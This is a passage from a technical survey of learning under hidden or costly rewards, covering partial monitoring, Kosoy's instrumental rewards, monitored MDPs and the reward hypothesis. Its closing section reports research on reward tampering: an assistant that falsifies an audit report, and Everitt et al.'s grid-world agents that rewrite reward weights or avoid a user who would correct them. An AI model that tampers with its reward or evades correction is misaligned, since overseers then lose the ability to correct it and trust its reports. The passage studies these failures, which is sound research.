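A rough calculation explains this rate. If the donor audits m times, she loses an amount proportional to m. Her estimate of how often A works will still be off by about 1/√m, so she may give to the wrong charity and lose an amount proportional to T/√m. The total loss is smallest when m is of the order of T^(2/3), and both losses are then of that order too. Against an adversary, she also has to spread her audits randomly over the whole period, because if she did them all in the first years, A could work during those years and then stop.

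A cheaper audit can change the class. Suppose the auditor keeps only part of the gift and passes the rest, a share f, to whichever charity he finds to work. The audit then does f units of good when A works and 0.5 · f when B does. At the border, this averages 2f/3, which is at least 1/3 if f is at least 1/2.

| Auditor's fee | Class | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trivial | 0 |
| Up to half of the gift | Easy | order of √T |
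| More than half of the gift | Hard | order of T^(2/3) |

When the fee is at most half, auditing is as good as either charity when she most needs to know more, so she loses nothing extra by learning then. Lattimore and Szepesvári find a similar threshold for a spam filter that loses 1 for each wrong guess and can pay c to learn the right answer. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) if c is above 1/2, and of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if c is positive and at most 1/2. This threshold equals the average loss of a filter that guesses blindly when half of all messages are spam.

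Sometimes the check is itself one of the two options. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a service that answers each question with either a cheap, weak language model or an expensive, strong one. If it sends out the weak model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. If it pays for the strong model's answer, which they assume to be correct, it also learns whether the weak model would have been right. The signals from choosing the strong model are enough to compare the two options, so this game is easy. The service also knows something about each question before it chooses, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that the same rates hold for games with this kind of information. Their algorithm uses it to estimate how likely the weak model is to be wrong, and it did better than earlier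 methods in their tests.

### Rustichini's benchmark

In a hopeless game, every policy has linear worst-case regret, so its growth rate cannot be used to distinguish a sensible policy from a foolish one. Rustichini (1998), in *Minimizing Regret*, studied regret for learners who see only a signal that depends on their own action and the other player's. He addressed the problem by comparing the learner with a benchmark it can reach.

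Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, define the benchmark as follows. Let q be the frequencies with which the outcomes actually occur, and let p be the probabilities with which a learner might choose its actions. Many other frequencies q′ may produce the same signals as q, whatever the learner does. The payoff that p guarantees is its lowest average payoff over all of these:

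ρ(p, q) = min u(p, q′), over all q′ that produce the same signals as q for every action

Rustichini's benchmark is the highest value of ρ(p, q) that any p achieves. Lugosi and colleagues argue that a learner cannot be expected to do better, because even if it knew the exact frequency of every signal, it would not know which of the matching q′ was the true one.

The donor gets the same notes however often each charity works, so the benchmark is the maximin value of a single gift, 1/3 of a unit a year. She can meet it in expectation from the first year by giving to A with probability 1/3 and to B otherwise, even if the working charity keeps changing.

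Rustichini proved that in every finite game some policy's average shortfall from this benchmark tends to zero, whatever the outcomes. His proof did not provide a practical method, but Lugosi and colleagues supplied one. In their method, the learner divides time into blocks and estimates the signal frequencies in each block, trying every action now and then. After each block, it shifts its probabilities towards actions that would have raised the guaranteed payoff. When signals are partly random and depend on both action and outcome, the average shortfall over T rounds is at most of the order of T^(−1/5), up to a logarithmic factor.

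According to Lattimore, later work reduced the total shortfall to the order of T^(2/3) for all finite games, so no finite game is hopeless by this standard. The other three classes also change, because Lattimore constructs a game with an exponent of 4/7. The learner in this game can find a best action by learning the sign of either of two unknown numbers, u and v. One kind of experiment reveals both u and v but always adds a lot to the shortfall. Another reveals only u but adds little when u and v are both close to zero.

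1. The learner runs the expensive experiments about T^(4/7) times, which measures both numbers to within about T^(−2/7). If either is larger than that, it knows what to do.
2. Otherwise, the cheap experiments cost only about T^(−2/7) each. The learner can run T^(6/7) of them for a total of T^(4/7), which measures u to within about T^(−3/7).
3. If the sign of u is still unclear, the learner guesses. A wrong guess costs at most about T^(−3/7) a round, which again adds up to T^(4/7).

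Lattimore conjectures that the possible exponents are 0, 1/2 and the series 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, which approaches 1/2.

### Learning or repeated maximin

The donor meets the benchmark by repeating her maximin policy every year, even though she learns nothing. If A works every year, her ordinary regret is 2T/3, twice the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. A donor who always gives to A because she is 70 per cent confident in it falls short of the benchmark by 1/3 of a unit every year if B is the charity that works. By her own prior, however, her gifts have an expected value of 0.7 units a year, while the maximin policy has an expected value of only 1/3.

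The benchmark can differ from maximin. Suppose a newspaper publishes a review at the end of each year that has a 0.8 probability of praising the charity that worked that year. If A works every year, 80 per cent of reviews will praise it. No other frequency of A working produces that figure, so the benchmark is 1, the most anyone could achieve. A donor who still gives to A only a third of the time falls short by 2/3 a year, and she has to use the reviews to meet the benchmark.

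There are also cases in between. In an example from Lugosi and colleagues, a learner can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or a risky action that pays 1 under the first of three outcomes and nothing under the others. Suppose a lamp always lights up under the first outcome, 90 per cent of the time under the second, and never under the third. If it lights up in 90 per cent of rounds, the second outcome may have occurred every time, so the benchmark is 1/2. If it lights up in 97 per cent, the first outcome must have occurred in at least 70 per cent of rounds, so the benchmark is 0.7. If it always lights up, the benchmark is 1.

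A learner also cannot lower the benchmark by avoiding informative actions, because the benchmark is defined using the signals of every available action, chosen or not. Once the donor can pay for an audit, the benchmark is what the best single gift would have achieved, even if she never buys the audit. The farmer who never sends his harvest to the merchant would fail by this standard, although nothing he observes contradicts his beliefs.

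In globally observable games, ordinary regret can grow more slowly than T. Lattimore proves that in all such games without degenerate actions, regret against Rustichini's benchmark grows at the same rate as ordinary regret. With degenerate actions, the rates can differ. In his example, ordinary regret grows like T^(2/3) and regret against Rustichini's benchmark grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

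The benchmark therefore requires a learner to find out whatever the signals can reveal. Maximin determines only how to handle the rest, and it has its usual weakness. If it is also possible that neither charity ever works, the donor's benchmark falls to zero, and every policy meets it.

One could keep the requirement to learn and use another rule for what the signals do not determine. Under minimax regret, the donor would give to A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Under expected utility with her prior of 0.7, she would give to A every year, and the benchmark would be 0.7. The thank-you notes are compatible with all three rules, so she must choose between them on some basis other than what she observes.

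## Rewards that can be tested but are not delivered

Some rewards never arrive as a signal, but an agent can learn about them by testing for them. Partial monitoring covers some of these cases, but only when the agent's actions don't affect what happens later. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) develops a theory for cases where they do.

### Two hypotheses that no experiment can separate

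Kosoy begins with a small POMDP in which learning is impossible. The agent has two actions, plus and minus, and always makes the same observation. The world starts in a neutral state with a reward of 1/2, and after that is in either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

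The agent knows the reward of every state, and no mistake is permanent, because the right action leads to the good state from anywhere. But each action earns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Over 100 actions, a policy's expected rewards under the two hypotheses therefore add up to 100, so it can expect at most 50 under at least one of them. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would earn 100. (If the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely and replaces the hidden reward with its expected value, every action earns 1/2 and this loss disappears from the calculation.)

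Theorists often assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, but this example shows that the assumption isn't enough. According to Kosoy, the problem arises because the good and bad states have different rewards even though no experiment could tell them apart.

### Instrumental states

Kosoy's solution is to assign rewards to what the agent could observe, not to the labels of states in a model. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of every future observation for every series of actions the agent could take. If two states in a model give the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state. The good and bad states above predict the same observation forever, so they count as one.

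For example, suppose a box with two buttons and a lamp works only once. Its instrumental state consists of the probability x that the lamp lights up if the agent presses the left button and the probability y that it lights up if the agent presses the right one. If the box works twice, the state also includes the probabilities for the second press, which can depend on which button the agent pressed first and whether the lamp lit up, so there are ten probabilities in total. Kosoy's agents act forever, so their instrumental states cover infinitely many steps.

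An *instrumental reward function* R gives each instrumental state a reward and has to meet two conditions. It must be *affine*, which means that for any states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(p · μ + (1 − p) · ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν)

To see why, suppose there is an even chance that the lamp lights up whichever button the agent presses, and an even chance that it never does. Since the agent can press only one button once, it cannot distinguish this from a box where x and y are both 0.5. If the reward were x · y, the first case would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 by the usual rule for lotteries, but the second only 0.25. The reward would again depend on a difference that no experiment could detect. The affine reward 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6y gives 0.55 in both cases.

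The reward function must also be *continuous*. Roughly, two instrumental states whose predictions agree for long enough must have almost the same reward. This excludes a reward that depends on whether a lamp will ever light up. The utility in Demski's button example is discontinuous for the same reason.

### What experiments can measure

In Kosoy's theory, an experiment is a rule for acting that eventually stops with probability 1 in every environment, together with a score for every record of actions and observations it could produce. The scores must stay within fixed limits. She proves that the instrumental reward functions are exactly the functions that such experiments can estimate without bias:

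R(μ) = the expected score of the experiment when it starts in state μ

"Without bias" means that the scores are right on average, though a single score can be far from the true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, scores between −2 and 2 are always enough.

For the box, the agent can estimate 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6y by pressing the left button with probability 1/3 and the right with probability 2/3. It scores 1 if the lamp lights and 0.1 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.1 + 0.9 × (x/3 + 2y/3), which equals the reward, even though the agent presses only one button.

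The proof in one direction is short. Mixing two states also mixes the probabilities of all possible records, so the expected score is affine. It is continuous because an experiment that always stops eventually is unlikely to run for very long. For the other direction, Kosoy divides the reward into parts that depend on longer and longer stretches of the future, finds an experiment for each part, and lets the agent choose among them at random.

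The score estimates the reward of the state in which the experiment began, and the experiment may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but opening it makes the manipulators in the box move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. The machine can check its work occasionally, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to end up with any paperclips.

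### Rewards that depend on memory

Suppose the donor pays for an audit, and the auditor reports that A works. This is good news if she gave to A last year and bad news if she gave to B, so she can use the report to work out last year's reward only if she remembers which one she gave to. Kosoy calls a reward function *semi-instrumental* if it can depend on the agent's past actions and observations as well as on the instrumental state. If the agent forgets its history, it may never be able to estimate such a reward again.

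Semi-instrumental reward functions are more general than purely instrumental ones, but Kosoy thinks the purely instrumental ones model goal-directed behaviour better. For any policy and any prior, it is easy to construct a semi-instrumental reward function that makes the policy Bayes-optimal. For example, the reward could be 1 as long as all of the agent's actions have followed the policy, and 0 otherwise. A donor with such a reward function could give to the mixed fund every year and be rational. She could verify her reward from memory, so requiring rewards to be testable doesn't exclude such cases. Kosoy suggests that being optimal for some purely instrumental reward function is a more demanding condition, though she doesn't prove how much it rules out.

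### Learning with interruptions

Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents that see their state but not its reward. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which bin each ball is in, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver. It can find out by experimenting on a ball.

Her algorithm modifies *posterior sampling*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, by adding experiments:

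1. The agent draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, using its posterior probabilities.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps between 1 and 2L − 1, or L steps on average.
3. It stops and runs an experiment to estimate the reward of the state it has reached.
4. It updates its probabilities and starts again.

Because the number of steps is random, the experiments sample the states that the agent actually visits.

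Let γ be the discount factor, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Kosoy measures Bayesian regret as a weighted average per step. As γ approaches 1, this regret is at most

C · ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

Here C is a constant that is the same for all problems, and t is the longest expected duration of an experiment. τ limits how much an agent can lose in total by being in a bad state instead of a good one. It is finite only if there are no *traps*, mistakes the agent can never make up for. D₁ and D₂ measure the variety of reward functions the agent considers possible. D₁ describes how quickly the number of distinguishable functions grows as we compare them more precisely, and D₂ is roughly the number of states the agent must test before it can predict the rewards of the others.

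If these numbers are fixed, regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. The part of the formula that depends on γ, including the cube root, falls from about 0.19 when γ is 0.999 to about 0.024 when γ is 0.999999. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about N = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so its total regret grows like N^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Hard games in partial monitoring have the same rate, for a similar reason. Experiments add regret proportional to 1/L per step, while errors in the estimated rewards add about √(L/N). The two are equal when L is of the order of N^(1/3), so an agent that looks ahead a thousand times further should run its experiments a tenth as often.

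The bound doesn't depend on how hard it is to learn the effects of actions. Kosoy explains that her proof also produces a second term that does depend on this. The second term shrinks faster and so disappears from the limit, but it could still be large in practice.

The bound also assumes that the agent already knows which experiment measures its reward, so somebody has to specify what the agent values in terms of possible observations. Kosoy suggests starting from a reward function for one model of the world and extending it to all others, perhaps by choosing the simplest extension, but she leaves this for future work. She also leaves open the case where the agent cannot see the state.

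### Values that no experiment could test

Kosoy's theory is also partly about what is worth valuing. She imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice probably won't see the result, but she could in principle measure whether people in Africa exist and how well they are doing. By contrast, Kosoy compares rewards that differ between indistinguishable states to concern for the flying spaghetti monster, whose existence would make no difference to how the world behaves.

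This argument is convincing about learning. If no experiment can distinguish two states, no agent can learn which of them its actions bring about. But this doesn't show that the difference between them is unimportant.

The donor with the thank-you notes is a difficult case for the theory because she gets the same notes whatever she does and whichever charity works. "A works" and "B works" are therefore the same instrumental state, and an instrumental reward function would have to give a gift to A the same reward in both cases, although the gift helps people in one and does nothing in the other. If she could once afford an audit and no longer can, her values would stop depending on whether the charity works for that reason alone.

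Kosoy's definition refers to the agent's own actions and observations because her algorithm has to run the experiment itself. An auditor could find out which charity works, and a definition that allowed for this would let distant people count, but an experiment that only somebody else can run doesn't help the donor learn. The definition that makes learning possible therefore excludes some things the donor could reasonably care about.

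Kosoy's bodyguard robot raises the same problem because it steps in front of a bullet and never learns whether the person it protected survived. Her theory assumes that observations continue forever, so she considers adding a special observation that the agent always receives after its death. But then all deaths lead to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 at each step while the person is alive and 0 afterwards. If being destroyed is worth 0.5, the robot would rather step in front of the bullet than see the person die, even when this could not save anyone. If it is worth 0, the robot never has a reason to sacrifice itself.

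Kosoy also considers treating the dead agent as a "ghost" that can still observe the world but not affect it. Different outcomes could then have different rewards, but she thinks this construction is fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

Kosoy concedes that unobservable rewards cause no formal difficulty if we require only Bayes-optimality and give up on learnability. A model can then include many states in which the robot is dead, all producing the same observation but with different rewards depending on whether the person survived. She considers this solution to have a serious drawback, since it rules out any analysis of regret.

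Kosoy's preferred compromise is for the agent to consult an advisor who knows about the traps. While the agent is alive, its rewards would have to be testable by safe experiments, but the rewards after its death could be anything. The agent could then learn from the advisor when a sacrifice is worthwhile. Kosoy thought it plausible that a regret bound could be proved for this arrangement, but had not proved one. She noted that such an agent would also help shut itself down if the advisor would choose that. She speculated that people who die for others similarly follow the advice of their society, although this could not explain a sacrifice by humanity as a whole.

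### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a decision theory that doesn't define value through the agent's own observations. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) was her way of handling environments that match none of an agent's hypotheses. The new theory's hypotheses describe both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs.

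*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a 2025 revision, describes the theory as formalizing the view that something exists if a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe. An agent that follows the theory doesn't regard itself as special. If the people charity A serves can be described as computations, the donor can care what happens to them even if none of her observations depends on it. The theory therefore allows "A works" and "B works" to differ in value, but it gives her no evidence about which is true, so she still has to rely on her prior.

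The 2021 version has its own restriction, *monotonicity*, which roughly means that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. A donor who wants to prevent suffering seems to have such a preference. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. The 2025 revision's new definitions remove the requirement.

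### Paying to see a reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, an agent sees the reward for a step only if it accepts a penalty. Kosoy treats this as a special case of her theory, which also allows experiments that take many steps and carry different penalties. Schulze and Evans (2018) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that when people provide the rewards, their labour is a significant expense. Active reinforcement learning lets the agent decide when the information is worth that expense.

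This decision is hard even when the agent only chooses repeatedly between slot machines. Krueger, Evans and colleagues explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that calculating the value of reward information is intractable even then. The agent can't judge each observation separately, since one may be worthless alone but valuable together with another, as with the donor's two newspaper reviews. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose several rules of thumb and compare them in experiments. Kosoy notes that the paper does not prove a regret bound.

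If actions have lasting effects, the agent must also work out where it needs to know the reward. In one of Schulze and Evans's examples, the path forks early, and the agent knows where each action leads but not what rewards it will find. It should observe the reward everywhere, despite the penalty for each observation, because every reward affects which way it should turn at the fork. Schulze and Evans relate such problems to *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*, which include the agent's beliefs in the state. Accepting a penalty for information is then an ordinary action that changes the belief part of the state.

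### Monitored decision processes

An agent cannot always get information by giving up reward for it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and no sensor is working, it receives no negative reward. It should not conclude that spilling water is fine, and it should not avoid the owner or break the sensors to escape criticism. It may have to plan its experiments for when the owner is home.

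In a *monitored MDP*, a separate process called the *monitor* determines whether the agent sees its reward. At each step, the agent chooses one action that affects the environment and one that affects the monitor. The environment produces a reward rᴱ and the monitor produces a reward rᴹ, which is often a cost. The agent always sees rᴹ, but it sees rᴱ only if the monitor shows it. Its goal is nevertheless to maximize the discounted sum of both:

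Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)

The monitor has its own state, which can change. For example, a sensor's battery may run down, or the agent may have to take several actions to switch the sensor on. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which a single action always reveals the reward. Monitored MDPs also differ from ordinary POMDPs, where the agent only partly observes the environment's state.

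In Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, the conditions under which an agent can learn to act optimally are as follows:

1. The agent can get from any combination of states and actions to any other, so there are no traps.
2. For every reward in the environment, there is some situation in which the monitor shows it.
3. The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or nothing.

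The first two conditions resemble Kosoy's requirements that there be no traps and that the agent can estimate each reward by some experiment. When all three conditions hold and the agent explores forever, a version of Q-learning finds an optimal policy. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates after every step.

### Why optimism fails

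Many learning algorithms explore optimistically. They start with high reward estimates for unfamiliar actions, try those actions, and lower the estimates if the observed rewards are smaller. Parisi and colleagues show with a simple example that this can fail when the agent cannot always observe its rewards.

An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin near it on the left and a large coin further away on the right. It sees the value of a coin only if it first pushes a button, and pushing the button subtracts from its reward. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and doesn't push the button. Since it doesn't see the coin's value, it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it does the same thing next time. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button at least once to learn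 this.

Ordinary posterior sampling can fail for the same reason. If pushing the button is a bad move under every hypothesis the agent considers possible, the agent will never push it, whichever hypothesis it draws. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this because it interrupts the sampled policy to run experiments, whether or not that policy includes them.

Parisi and colleagues use a different method. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. At time t, it finds the least-tried state-action pair, which it has tried n times, and calculates (log t)/n. If this exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it does whatever seems best. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, the agent makes fewer than 15 such trips for each pair in its first million steps. It never stops exploring, but the share of its time spent exploring shrinks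 to zero.

To find its way, the agent learns a separate set of values that measure how quickly it can reach each combination. It learns these by giving itself a signal of 1 whenever it reaches the combination, and it can observe this signal even when the monitor hides the reward. Its exploration therefore doesn't depend on estimates of the rewards it is trying to discover.

### The 2024 experiments

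Parisi and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the agent should collect a coin worth 1 and ignore others worth 0.1. Some worlds also contained quicksand, toxic clouds or a current that pushed the agent away from the large coin. They combined these worlds with five monitors of increasing difficulty.

| Monitor | How the agent sees rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Each positive or negative reward is visible half of the time | none |
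| Ask | The agent asks for the current reward | 0.2 per request |
| Button | The agent switches monitoring on or off at a button in one corner | 0.2 per step while monitoring is on |
| Many experts | The agent asks an expert, but only one, chosen at random, is available at a time | 0.2 per request |
| Level up | The agent performs a sequence of monitor actions, and a mistake sends it back to the start | 0.2 per action |

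Parisi and colleagues compared their method with five other ways of exploring, including optimism and taking random actions some of the time. All six agents used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and learned a model of the rewards to fill in the values they couldn't see. The researchers ran every combination 100 times with different random numbers.

When all rewards were visible and actions had predictable effects, optimism worked best, as expected. But it often settled on a poor policy even with the random monitor, which imposed no penalty. The agent had to estimate the missing rewards from its model, and early errors in the model discouraged the exploration that could have corrected them. The other four methods also learned poor policies in most runs, especially with the harder monitors. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor.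 It also observed many more rewards during training.

These results show that an agent can benefit from accepting a penalty for information that it will eventually stop seeking. In every world where monitoring carries a penalty, the best policy is to collect the large coin without observing its reward, but the agent can learn this only by observing the reward first. However, the worlds were small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state, and every reward was visible in some situation. Parisi and colleagues proposed both the method and the tests, and they left larger or continuous worlds for future work.

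### When some rewards stay hidden

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* is one of two 2025 papers that extend this work. Its agent learns how the monitor works so that it can plan which rewards to observe and visit states where it is more likely to see them. This is more direct than trying every combination of state and action equally often, since many of them may reveal nothing about the reward.

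The paper also covers cases where the agent can never observe some of the rewards. It requires the agent to be *minimax-optimal*, which amounts to applying maximin to those rewards. Suppose an agent can take a coin that it knows is worth 0.1 or open a chest that could be worth anything from −1 to 1, whose contents it will never see. It should take the coin, even if the chest is worth 1. In the household example, this would make the robot cautious in rooms where nobody can judge its behaviour.

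*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives a monitored MDP whose rewards are never observable as an example of a "hopeless" one. Maximin gives no guidance in that case unless the agent knows something about the rewards in advance, as the donor does from her table of utilities.

The same paper studies agents that use *function approximation*, which means they estimate rewards from features that different states share. This lets them apply what they learned in one place to another. A robot that has received negative rewards for spilling water in the kitchen could infer that spills are also bad in a bedroom without sensors. This inference is sensible if the rooms are alike in the relevant respects, but the robot cannot check that if it never observes the bedroom's rewards.

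Kosoy would exclude rewards from an agent's goal if no experiment could ever reveal them. In a monitored MDP, by contrast, the monitor affects only what the agent sees, and every reward counts towards the goal even if the agent can never observe it. This suits the donor better, but her goal can then include things she cannot learn about.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) considers a related problem, in which a learner explores before it sees the reward function. The learner decides how many rounds of exploration it needs based on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. During these rounds it sees states and actions but no rewards. It then receives the reward function and, without exploring further, has to produce a policy whose expected reward is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible. In the *reward-agnostic* version, the learner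 knows in advance which class of functions the reward will come from. A household robot could use this approach to learn its way around before anyone tells it which rooms to clean. The learner can explore without rewards because it receives the reward function before it chooses its final policy, whereas the donor has to choose every gift without seeing any rewards.

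## Reward signals and human judgement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent receives utility as a numerical signal, that the sum of these numbers can express the agent's goal, and that they keep measuring what the designer cares about.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of "a received scalar signal", a single number the agent receives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences can be described this way. Like Savage, they start from preferences, but their agent compares lotteries over histories of observations and actions. The probabilities in these lotteries are known, so the agent's preferences only have to determine utilities, not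 probabilities as well.

Four of their axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness and transitivity are the same as in Savage's theory. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

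These axioms give every history a utility, so we can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, and guaranteeing that such a reward exists requires another axiom.

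Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show what different axioms achieve. Under *memorylessness*, what has already happened doesn't affect how the agent ranks what could come next. Each step t then has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and the utility of t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

A plan's value is not yet a plain sum of each year's value, because one year's choice can change how much good the next year's work does. Suppose a loud fundraising campaign does 2 units of good but annoys so many helpers that next year's work does only half as much, while a quiet campaign does 1 unit and has no such effect. Next year's project is worth either 4 or 3.5 units before any such loss. Choosing the option that looks better in each year taken alone yields 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 units, which is less than the 1 + 3.5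 = 4.5 units from choosing the other option both times.

The stronger axiom of *additivity* rules this out. It implies, for example, that the agent is indifferent between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings t followed by h, and tails brings nothing. In the other, heads brings t alone, and tails brings h alone. Their expected utilities are ½(r(t) + m(t) · u(h)) and ½(r(t) + u(h)), which are equal only if m(t) is 1 or u(h) is 0. Under additivity, the utility of a history is therefore the sum of its rewards.

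Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, lies between memorylessness and additivity. It allows each step t to have its own discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and requires that putting t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t). They prove that a Markov reward with this kind of discounting represents preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

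Markov rewards can't capture some simple goals. Suppose an agent should act differently in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. The right action in one situation then depends on what the agent did in the other, so no Markov reward captures this goal. The designer can solve this by including the earlier action in the description of the state.

### Goals that don't fit

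In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, perhaps without noticing. Completeness is doubtful if some values, such as happiness and justice, are not comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk, as Allais's gambles show. They want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't reject the reward hypothesis.

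Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits can also violate independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi should be as fast as possible without exceeding an average energy budget. The coastal road just meets the budget, the motorway is faster but one unit over, and the back streets are slow but one unit under. The taxi should prefer the coastal road to the motorway. But if a coin toss sends it through the back streets half the time, it can take the motorway the other half and still meet the budget on average, so it should now prefer the motorway.

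The assumption that the agent gets feedback comes from the word "received" in the reward hypothesis, not from any of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues interpret the word in two ways. If the goal concerns only what the agent observes, the agent can calculate the reward from its observations. If the goal belongs to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does, the designer has to send the agent the reward.

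### Starting from rewards

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, work in the opposite direction. They take rewards as given and derive probabilities. Their agent considers *contracts*, each of which lists a positive or negative reward for every possible event. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
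2. A contract is acceptable exactly when the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, is rejectable.
3. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that loses in every event is not.

They prove that such an agent has unique probabilities for the events. It accepts contracts with a positive expected reward and rejects those with a negative one. With two events, each contract is a point in a plane, and the acceptable contracts fill one half of it. The slope of the boundary gives the probabilities. For the donor, a contract that yields 3 if A works and −7 if B works lies on the boundary, because 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.

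Savage had to derive probabilities and utilities together, so his approach allowed for the donor's neighbour, who made the same choices as the donor while assigning a probability of 0.5. She is also indifferent to the contract, but only because its results are worth 4.2 and −4.2 to her, and Sunehag and Hutter would count that as a different contract. Fixing the rewards in advance removes this ambiguity by assumption. The rewards must also be utilities rather than money, since somebody may sensibly accept a small bet and refuse the same bet a thousand times over.

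Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to a series of decisions by treating the choice of a policy as one decision. They add that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two equally good pizzas at the same price only needs to know which company is more likely to deliver on time. In their setting the agent observes the event afterwards, but the proof uses only the agent's willingness to accept contracts, so it also covers contracts that nobody settles.

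### When the agent can alter the signal

Suppose the donor hires a software assistant to make her gifts, and an auditor reports how much good each gift did. The assistant shares her prior of 0.7 that A works. It can either give to A or waste the money and alter the report to show 1.

| Action | Expected number in the report | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| Give to A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter the report | 1 | 0 |

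An assistant that maximizes the number in the report alters the report, while one that maximizes the good done gives to A. If the alteration succeeds only with probability q, and the report shows 0 when it fails, the first assistant attempts it whenever q is above 0.7. When neither assistant can alter reports, the number always equals the good done and both act alike, so the donor can't tell from gifts made under those conditions which kind she has hired.

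Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind. An agent tampers with its reward if it interferes with the program that calculates the observed reward or with the information the program uses. Everitt and colleagues wrote that systems in 2019 mostly could not tamper in serious ways, but they expected the problem to become more common as agents improved.

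Their main example is a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The observed reward is

w_D · (diamonds in the goal area) + w_R · (rocks in the goal area)

The intended weights are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with these reversed by mistake. A user corrects the weights if the agent passes by, and the agent can also switch each weight between 1 and −1 by standing on a certain tile. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The table shows their final rewards in a world with one diamond and two rocks.

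| Agent | Behaviour | Reward by the program's final weights | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets both weights to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current weights and foresees that new weights would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current weights and ignores that new weights would change its behaviour | Lets the user correct the weights and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

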